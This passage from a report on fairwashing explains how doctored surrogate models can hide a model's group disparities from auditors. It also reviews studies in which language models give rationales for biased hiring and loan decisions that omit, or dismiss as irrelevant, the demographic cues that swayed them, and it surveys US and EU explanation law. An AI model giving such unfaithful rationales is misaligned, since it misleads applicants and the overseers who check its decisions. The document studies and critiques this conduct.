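The census and marketing results are stronger evidence than the credit card results, because the credit card models had a parity gap of at most 0.03, which left hardly any disparity to hide. An honest logistic regression on the census data agreed with the model on about 95% of people, so an explanation that agreed on 93% would not look suspicious.

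The Florida result is a partial success at best. Halving a gap of 0.28 requires disagreement on at most 7% of people, but the surrogates lost as much as 12 percentage points of fidelity, from about 94% to 81%. An auditor who knew that an honest surrogate could reach 94% would have reason to question the drop. When Aïvodji and colleagues limited the parity gap in the Florida data to 0.05, about a fifth of the models' own gap, fidelity fell to about 73%. So when both groups are large, a large gap is considerably harder to hide than a small one.

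The researchers tested the surrogates on new people, using a sixth of each dataset that had played no part in producing them. The trade-off between fidelity and fairness was close to that for the complainant group. Some surrogates lost a good deal of fidelity, but most would have passed. Machine learning normally carries over to new data in this way. A doctored surrogate is a set of general rules, and if the new people come from the same population as the complainants, the rules will approve a similar share of each group as they did among the complainants. Aïvodji and colleagues add that existing techniques for making fair models hold up on new data could reduce the remaining differences.

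In the second test, the researchers made a surrogate for one kind of model and checked it against the other three, as if the provider had replaced its system. One surrogate for the census data had to satisfy predictive equality, a measure that compares the groups only on people who turned out not to deserve the favourable decision. It agreed with the neural network it was made for on 95% of people, and with the other three models on 94%, 95% and 93%.

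This result is less surprising than it looks, because the four models were trained on the same data and gave the same decision for about 95% of people. If a surrogate differs from the first model on 5% of people, and that model differs from the second on another 5%, the surrogate can differ from the second on at most 10%. Transfer between such similar models is therefore nearly guaranteed. A real update might involve new data, new inputs or a new lending policy, and the experiment cannot show whether an old surrogate would still match the model after such changes. But many updates are small, and after those a provider could probably keep using the same misleading explanation.

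Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity and changes in it are not reliable ways to detect fairwashing. Their evidence supports this for overall fidelity. They also suggest that doctored surrogates might have low fidelity for particular subgroups. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where a surrogate with 98% overall fidelity was wrong about one in five members of the minority.

### The Rashomon set

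Fairwashing is possible because a model rarely has a single best explanation. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that perform almost equally well on a task.

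For explanations, the task is to imitate the black-box model. Let *c*\* be the best surrogate of some kind, such as the best logistic regression, and let *L*(*c*) measure how badly a surrogate *c* imitates the model. For a small tolerance τ, the Rashomon set is

$$R = \{\, c : L(c) \le (1+\tau)\,L(c^*) \,\}$$

Suppose *L* is the share of people on whom the surrogate disagrees with the model. If the best surrogate disagrees on 5% and τ is 0.2, the set contains every surrogate of that kind that disagrees on 6% or less. All of them have a fidelity of at least 94%, so fidelity alone gives little reason to prefer one over another. But as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes, surrogates with comparable fidelity often differ in how fair they look.

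The share of applicants on whom a surrogate and the model disagree limits how far their gaps can differ. In the lender's example, with groups of equal size and a gap of 20 points, disagreement on 6% of applicants can move the gap by up to 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 points in either direction, so the surrogates in the set could show gaps anywhere from 8 to 32 points. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, a surrogate could show no gap at all. The true range is usually narrower, because a logistic regression or a rule list cannot produce every pattern of decisions.

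The true range is hard to find because listing every model in the set is generally impractical. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers list the set where they can, sample from it, or search it for models with a particular property. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) introduced a search method that sets a minimum acceptable performance, then finds the models that meet it with the smallest and largest disparities between groups.

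Coston and colleagues designed their method to help people find fairer models. US regulators sometimes investigate whether a lender could have made more loans to minority applicants without more defaults. If an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity exists, the lender will struggle to justify the one it uses as a business necessity. They used the method on credit data to build a model with smaller disparities than the existing one. They also examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, and found that it had a larger disparity between Black and white defendants than any model in the set of good models.

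Aïvodji and colleagues applied the same method to surrogates, with fidelity in place of accuracy. If even the fairest-looking high-fidelity surrogate of a given kind has a parity gap close to the model's, fairwashing with that kind of surrogate will fail. If one has almost no gap, the risk is high. For logistic regression surrogates of a neural network, they found a wider range of parity gaps in the census data than in the Florida data. This agrees with their other experiments, in which hiding the gap reduced fidelity far less in the census data.

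If a lender uses the method to find a fairer model of equal accuracy and adopts it, some people who would have been refused get loans, but if it uses the method to find a fairer surrogate of equal fidelity and publishes it, every decision stays the same. Searching for a surrogate is also easier in one respect. Coston and colleagues had to allow for the fact that a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but a lender does know its own model's decision on every applicant.

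The range measures what a provider could do, so a wide range is not evidence that the provider did anything wrong. It also depends on the kind of surrogate and the tolerance chosen. A range for logistic regressions may not hold for decision trees, so an auditor who assessed the risk for one would have to repeat the work if the provider offered the other. A tolerance of 10% will reveal fewer fair-looking surrogates than one of 30%.

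An honest provider also has to pick one surrogate from the set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines a similar choice among equally accurate decision-making models, and whether it is enough to choose arbitrarily or someone has to look for the fairest. With explanations, looking for the fairest is the problem, because the fairest-looking surrogate can understate the model's gap. Suppose the lender's analysts fit five surrogates, all with a fidelity of about 95%, and their gaps are 12, 15, 18, 19 and 21 points. The analysts publish the first because it "presents best". They have altered nothing and can truthfully report its fidelity, but the public sees a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

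## Do language models give innocent reasons for biased decisions?

An employer that screens job applicants with a language model can have the model write a reason for each decision. If the decisions are biased but the reasons mention only skills and experience, readers may wrongly conclude that the decisions are fair. A fair-looking surrogate can give the same false impression, but a provider has to search for one or pick it from several, whereas nobody has to choose the language model's wording.

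### Why a rationale can leave out the cause

A language model writes a rationale the way it writes any other text, by producing one likely piece after another. It has learned from human writing what a reason for rejecting a candidate sounds like, but the reason it gives may not match the computation behind the decision. Many models now write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, so the answer can depend on that reasoning. But the name on the résumé is still part of the input, and it can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

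Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The models' reasoning often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had influenced it. In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, an intelligent and compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time instead of 26%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

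Matton and colleagues used this idea to measure faithfulness. For each piece of information in a question, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when that piece changes and how often the explanations cite it. The more closely the two correlate, the more faithful the explanations are. The problem extended beyond social bias to medical questions, where GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers.

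### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester changes only the name or another demographic cue in an application, then compares the model's decisions and stated reasons for the two versions. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) includes a pair of responses from Claude Sonnet 4 to résumés that differed only in name and pronouns. Each résumé described about 20 years of military IT work, supervisory experience and a degree in electrical engineering. The job was at Meta, where more than 200 applicants were competing for 20 interviews.

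| | Tamika Williams (she/her) | Todd Baker (he/him) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | interview | reject |
| Military background | core skills are transferable | may not suit a tech company |
| Technology | may not match Meta's current needs | no mention of modern tools |
| Résumé format | could be more polished | outdated |
| Race or gender | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Each response would look reasonable on its own. Apart from a missing location, every weakness held against Baker also appears in the response that recommended Williams. These shared weaknesses may have counted against both candidates, but they cannot explain why only one got an interview. Baker would see only his own rejection, so he could not make this comparison.

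One pair is weak evidence. This one changed race and gender together, and the model might have decided differently if asked again about the same name. Testers therefore use many résumés and count how often the decision flips. If *N* is the number of résumés, *n*₁ the number that win an interview only under the first kind of name, and *n*₂ the number that win one only under the second, then

$$\text{difference in interview rates} = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{N}$$

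Suppose that the decision changes with the name for 80 of 1,000 résumés, and that 60 of these win an interview only with a Black-sounding name and 20 only with a White-sounding one. The interview rate is 4 percentage points higher with Black-sounding names. If the changes were random, they should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The tester would then read the reasons given for those 80 résumés.

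Even current models often change their decisions at random. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. With nothing changed, an average run dropped 30% of Luna's usual top-five candidates and 18% of Sol's. Adding a name or demographic label pushed out 25% to 50% of the top five with Luna and 4% to 15% with Sol. A tester who ran each version once could easily have blamed the name for changes that happen anyway. Neither model's scores or rankings showed a statistically significant demographic effect, although Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this much noise can hide a real one. Both models had to rate each CV against seven fixed criteria, which may leave less room for bias than an open question. The study did not examine the models' stated reasons, so it cannot show whether those reasons would reveal any bias.

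A paired test can also mislead if the two versions differ in more than identity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1% to 3%. But the researchers had also described the men in words such as "technical" and the women in words such as "understanding". When they gave both versions the same description, male names, titles and pronouns still raised estimates in some tests. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The models' written recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, but those differences mostly reflected the adjectives the researchers had added.

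### Biased interviews, neutral reasons

Earlier studies had found that telling a language model not to discriminate nearly eliminated racial and gender bias in its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this still worked in realistic conditions, using GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Each prompt contained a résumé and one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

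The instructions worked when the prompts were simple. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

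Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasons that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in conditions where the models were significantly biased. They looked for mentions of race or gender with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and neither method found any.

The prompts may have contributed to this. They limited the reasoning to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for minor influences, and told the models not to consider race or gender, which might discourage a model from mentioning either. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason at length. In one scenario, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. The researchers checked the 63 résumés on which its decision had flipped and again found no reasoning that acknowledged a demographic factor, which a lack of room does not explain.

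Whenever a bias appeared in these tests, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found bias in the same direction across 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical candidates, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Other tests found different biases, such as the higher salary estimates for men. A reader who checks rationales only for the prejudices familiar from human employers could therefore look for the wrong bias.

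### Editing the model's internal representations

Paired tests show that a name changed the decision, but they don't show what happened inside the model. Karvonen and Marks investigated this in the four open models by editing their activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They fed each model short artificial scenarios and averaged its activations separately for Black and White people. The difference between the two averages was the "race direction". They found a gender direction in the same way.

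Let **v** be the activations at some point in the text, **u** the race direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. The edit replaces **v** with

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ measures how far the activations lie along the race direction. If White candidates average 2 on this scale and Black candidates average 6, *b* is 4. The edit then sets the value to 4 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

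Applying the edit at every layer of the model reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked on résumés that had no names and signalled race only through a college affiliation, such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race had been affecting their decisions. If the models had been responding to the colleges' academic prestige instead, editing a direction found from unrelated scenarios about race would have been less likely to reduce the gaps.

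The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for the smallest Gemma model. That model also became more lenient, selecting 67% of candidates for interview in the realistic setting instead of 54%. Closing a gap between two groups cannot explain a rise that large. The method requires access to the model's activations, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not usually have.

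### Finding biases that nobody thought to test

A tester who changes names will miss a bias that depends on something else. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might influence the decision.
2. For each feature, a language model rewrites many applications in two versions, one that adds or emphasises the feature and one that removes it.
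3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether the flipped decisions favour one version.
5. Another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. The method reports a bias only if at most 30% of them cite the feature.

The researchers used this method to test seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In hiring, biases that the models didn't mention shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found biases that earlier researchers had not tested for, including a preference for loan applications written in a formal tone.

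In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the two decisions differed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, its reasoning treated the ratio as too serious a problem to overcome for one applicant, but as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. The rejected applicant might have tried to pay off some debts, even though debt did not explain why the decisions differed.

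To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model known biases. The method found 85% of the biases that the model had instructions to hide, and correctly ignored all of those that the model stated openly. But some of the biases it reported may be false alarms, because its rewritten applications can differ in unintended ways, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for a third of them.

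Many influences did appear in the models' reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about them of the seven models. 67.5% of its ordinary responses mentioned one race-related feature, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, its reasoning sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage that "adds diversity value".

However, mentioning a feature is a low standard of honesty. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a dismissal as a mention, so it would miss a model that was influenced by race but wrote that race was irrelevant, even though that false denial could be worse for an applicant than not mentioning race at all.

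### Does writing out reasons change the decision?

If a model's stated reasoning had no bearing on its answer, biased answers would be just as likely after fair reasoning as after biased reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this link in five small open models, using the BBQ questions. In one question of this kind, two people of different races visit a restaurant that blows up, and the model has to say who did it. The right answer is that there is not enough information.

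The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. If half the answers and half the reasoning texts were biased, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the two agreed in three cases out of four. So biased reasoning is a useful warning sign, but unbiased reasoning is poor evidence that the answer is fair. The true link could be stronger, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and relied on another language model to label the reasoning.

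They also found that the reasoning can affect the answer. When they put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, the answers generally became fairer, and biased reasoning made them worse. Asking a model to reason won't necessarily make it fairer, because the model may write biased reasoning. In their tests, step-by-step reasoning helped some models and harmed others.

Later studies found the same mixture. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore that had no names but included languages, hobbies and volunteer work typical of different groups. Some prompts asked for two or three sentences of explanation before the decision. When the models compared candidates directly, asking for an explanation raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 0.065 to 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they scored candidates separately,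 it rose from 0.063 to 0.072. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, with no significant tendency either way. The average increases are therefore weak evidence that asking for explanations increases bias, but the results give employers no reason to expect that it will reduce bias.

Larger improvements are possible. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, studied gender bias in five open models, using questions whose right answer was always that there wasn't enough information to tell. On BBQ, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of right answers from 43% to 76% for a Llama model and from 64% to 95% for a Mistral model. But on another set of questions, about social and economic status, it lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model specially trained to reason.

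Pearman and colleagues also found openly biased statements about gender in some of the model's reasoning, which a reader could have caught. They conclude that the improvements were superficial, partly because a simple classifier could usually predict from the model's activations whether it would give a stereotyped answer. This shows that the activations contain information about the upcoming answer, but it does not prove that the improvements were superficial.

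Karvonen and Marks found the clearest case of reasoning removing a bias in hiring. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered only "yes" or "no" about jobs at Meta, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for that last test because the newer one rejected almost everyone. The gap may have returned because close decisions leave more room for small influences, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

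### Explanations of unequal quality

Two applicants could receive the same fair decision but unequal explanations of it. One rejected candidate might learn exactly what experience she lacks, while another is told only that he did not meet the requirements. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested for this by giving five models 80 pairs of scenarios about hiring, medicine, credit and law. The scenarios in each pair differed only in the person's name or another demographic detail. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

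The study's main finding is that explanations differed significantly within pairs on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This is much less alarming than it seems, because the test checked only whether the size of the difference was above zero, not which group got the longer or more positive text. Almost any two texts that are not identical would meet that standard. The study also had no baseline for how much a model's explanations vary when the person stays the same.

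The comparisons that kept track of direction are more informative. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Explanations for Muslim applicants made about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for Christian applicants, although this came from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for White people, which was not significant. Four of the 25 such comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The differences for women and Muslim applicants therefore deserve a larger study, preferably one in which people judge how useful the explanations are. Veldanda used only automatic measures, and a longer explanation can just be more repetitive.

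### Is it fairwashing if nobody intends it?

These rationales have the same effect on readers as deliberate fairwashing. Someone who reads a hundred rationales about skills and experience will probably conclude that race played no part, and may stop looking for a disparity. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that reasoning that omits an influence undermines oversight whether or not the omission is deliberate. If fairwashing is defined as requiring only a false impression of fairness, these rationales qualify once someone relies on them as evidence that the decisions are fair.

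But the word also implies that someone is to blame, and the studies do not establish that. They show that models leave out influences on their decisions, but not that the models conceal these influences or that developers trained them to hide bias. Training could produce this result by accident, as Lipton feared, if the people who rate a model's answers mark down rationales that mention a candidate's race, but none of these experiments tested whether this is the cause.

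Intent is easier to judge in the employer that uses the model. An employer that copies the rationales into its letters without testing them may be careless, but it has not set out to deceive anyone. An employer that runs a paired test, finds a gap of 10 points and still presents the rationales as proof that its hiring is fair is deceiving people, even though the model wrote the rationales. The employer might also respond to the gap by telling the model never to mention race. The letters would then look less biased, but the employer would have no assurance that the decisions had changed. Every prompt in the Karvonen and Marks study warned against bias, and the gaps still appeared.

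## Has this happened in practice, and would the law catch it?

No court or regulator is publicly known to have found that a provider doctored its explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. The fairwashing experiments show that a provider could do this, but the researchers trained the models themselves on public datasets, so their results don't show how often companies do it.

The lack of a proven case is also weak evidence that it never happens. A refused applicant sees one letter and cannot compare it with the model, so a convincing false explanation would attract few complaints. Anyone who discovered that an explanation was false would have to show that the provider meant to mislead people, and the provider could usually blame its explanation method. Most documented cases involve incomplete or empty explanations, without proof of intent.

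### Facebook's explanations of its ads

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this ad?" for an explanation of any ad they see. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested how accurate these explanations were. They gave 35 volunteers, mostly colleagues and relatives, a browser extension that recorded 26,173 ads and their explanations. They also ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at the volunteers, so that they could compare the targeting they had chosen with Facebook's explanations. Of these campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

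In 79 of those 96 campaigns, the researchers combined two or three attributes, such as interests, so that an ad went only to people who had all of them. Facebook never named more than one in its explanations. If the attributes were of the same type, it always named the most common one, which told the user least. For example, the explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games. If the types differed, Facebook named demographic attributes rather than behaviour, although earlier research had found that users often consider behaviour more sensitive. Andreou and colleagues warned that advertisers could use this pattern to hide discriminatory targeting.

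Some explanations also suggested things that were untrue. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, but in every explanation Facebook said that the advertiser might want to reach people in a particular place, which was always the volunteer's location at the time. The researchers call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook presented the location only as a possible reason. They did not believe that Facebook was misleading people on purpose. The explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading, but nobody has shown that they were deceptive.

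The volunteers were not typical Facebook users, but this matters less than it would in a survey, because one counterexample is enough to show that the explanations are not always complete. A bigger limitation is that these ad explanations covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook's algorithm then selects which of the eligible people see the ad, a step the researchers left for future work. Even a full list of the advertiser's choices would have explained only part of why a user saw an ad.

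In 2023, Facebook added a "Your activity" section to these explanations, according to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), an audit of the company's ad controls and explanations. The section lists the user's actions that influenced which ads they received. Machine learning models similar to those that help deliver the ads generate the list, which makes it a post-hoc explanation. It covers a part of the process that the older explanations ignored, but similar models can produce different reasons, so its faithfulness needs testing too.

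Andreou and colleagues could test Facebook's ad explanations because anyone can buy an ad and so know its true targeting. A loan applicant has no comparable way to find out a bank's real rule.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Poor explanations can also make people suspect a model of discrimination that an investigation then fails to find. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Other customers made similar complaints.

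"The algorithm decided" is a placebic explanation, much like the maths website's statement that an algorithm calculated its recommendations. The pupils who read that statement had little at stake, but Hansson wanted an explanation for a specific disparity, and the empty answer made him angrier.

The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no violation of fair lending law. For the decisions that people had complained about, the bank could identify the factors responsible, such as credit scores, debts and income. Some couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but lenders assess each person's own credit history. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

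So the bank had reasons for its decisions but failed to pass them on. The department could establish this because it could demand the bank's records. Its finding concerned unlawful discrimination, which is narrower than unfairness. A different measure of fairness might have shown a disparity that the law permits.

### Published bias audits in New York City

Some laws require statistics about a model's decisions instead of reasons for them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selected 60% of one group and 40% of another, the second group's impact ratio would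 be 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The summary also, by design, gives no reason for any particular decision. A rejected candidate could learn that the tool selects fewer people like her, but not whether this had anything to do with her own rejection.

Few employers seem to publish an audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for audits from 391 employers and found only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their tools are covered. An employer with an unflattering audit has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so published audits may show better results than a typical tool would get.

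The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. These figures are evidence of missing audits and weak enforcement, but not of falsified audits.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

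The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to send refused applicants specific reasons for the refusal. The CFPB provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. The checklist makes it easy for a lender to tick the nearest reason, even if that was not why it refused.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against giving inaccurate or incomplete reasons for their credit decisions. If a model refused someone credit because of her profession, the reason "insufficient projected income" would be inaccurate and probably unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted her future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. Either explanation could also be deceptive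 if the lender chose it to hide the real reason. The examples are hypothetical, and the circular gives no figures on how many lenders give such explanations.

A case that the circular cites comes closer to deliberate concealment. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the credit card company CompuCredit. According to the CFPB's summary, the complaint alleged that the company had reduced customers' credit limits partly because they had shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. The commission also alleged that CompuCredit had not told customers that such purchases could count against them. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. If they were true, CompuCredit deceived its customers by omission, but the complaint was about what it left out when marketing the card, not about a false reason for a particular decision.

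The law requires faithfulness up to a point, because the stated reasons must "accurately describe" the factors behind the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if that was not the factor it used. But the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted, so it could satisfy this rule by giving "place of residence" as a reason, without disclosing that the income requirement is £13,000 higher in the south of the city.

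The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how this duty applies to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants specific reasons even if they do not understand their own model well enough to give them, and the 2023 circular repeated this. The *Withdrawn Guidance* list on the CFPB's website gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for both.

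A lender that sends false reasons is still breaking the law, despite the withdrawal of the 2023 circular. The circular was, by its own terms, a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements. Its argument rested on the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, none of which the withdrawal repealed. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's published view that a black-box model is no excuse, along with a signal to lenders that the regulator might act on that view.

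State attorneys general, state regulators and the Department of Justice can also enforce the Act. For banks with assets of $10 billion or less, the federal banking regulators enforce it instead of the CFPB. Applicants can also sue, but they need some reason to think the letter is false.

### The European right to the reasons "actually applied"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means.

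The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to provide meaningful information, or at least to justify adequately why it could not. Another court had to enforce that decision and asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

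According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Supplying the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The German data protection website datenschutz-notizen adds that the information must relate to the individual case, and that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

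An explanation needs more than fidelity to meet the "actually applied" requirement. Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogate had perfect fidelity but would fail because it left out the prohibited feature that the model used. The ruling also goes further than US law by requiring the company to explain how it used the data, not just which data it used.

The CJEU suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation can be true and still hide the postcode rule. The court described it as one possible way to make an explanation intelligible, so a bank could not rely on a counterfactual that left out important data.

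The accuracy of Dun & Bradstreet's information was in dispute. The headnote to the CJEU's judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), lists "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among the issues. The headnote to the advisory *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) also mentions whether the information was consistent with the customer's rating. European courts have already faced the question of whether an explanation matches the decision. On the Austrian court's findings, Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was incomplete, but nobody found that the company had falsified one.

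The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could argue that it does not apply if a loan officer seriously considered the case. The bank could not avoid the duty by having an employee approve every output without reading it, but an applicant may find it hard to prove that this happened.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right that covers some decisions in which people take part. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk on the European Commission's website, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health,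 safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must give the explanation. In the loan example, this is the bank.

Article 86 does not explicitly require the explanation to be accurate. A court might well hold that a false explanation cannot be meaningful, but the wording is weaker than "actually applied" in the CJEU's ruling or "accurately describe" in the US commentary. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an article arguing that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The right is most likely to matter when a person makes the final decision with help from a model.

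It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its application date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. An amending law published in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the general date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the main requirements for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet. The amendment does not explain how these provisions fit together.

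Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders' systems have no such deadline. While the delay was still being negotiated, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that it could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the Act. The exemption covers the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so as worded it also removes the right to an explanation. A bank that put its model into service in 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to answer a request under Article 86.

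### Trade secrets and who can check

Lenders have legitimate reasons to keep their models confidential, but as a result, people who receive an explanation cannot check whether it is faithful.

In the United States, this conflict seldom arises when a lender writes the letter. The lender has to name factors but not the formula, so it can comply without disclosing much that is secret. But the applicant cannot verify the factors. A regulator can demand the lender's records, and a court can order the lender to give the other side documents on condition that they stay confidential.

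As datenschutz-notizen explains, Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

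The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The most useful evidence for applicant 7 would be applicant 3's case, but the bank could not simply send him her file. An authority could look at both files and tell him what he needs to know, perhaps without identifying her.

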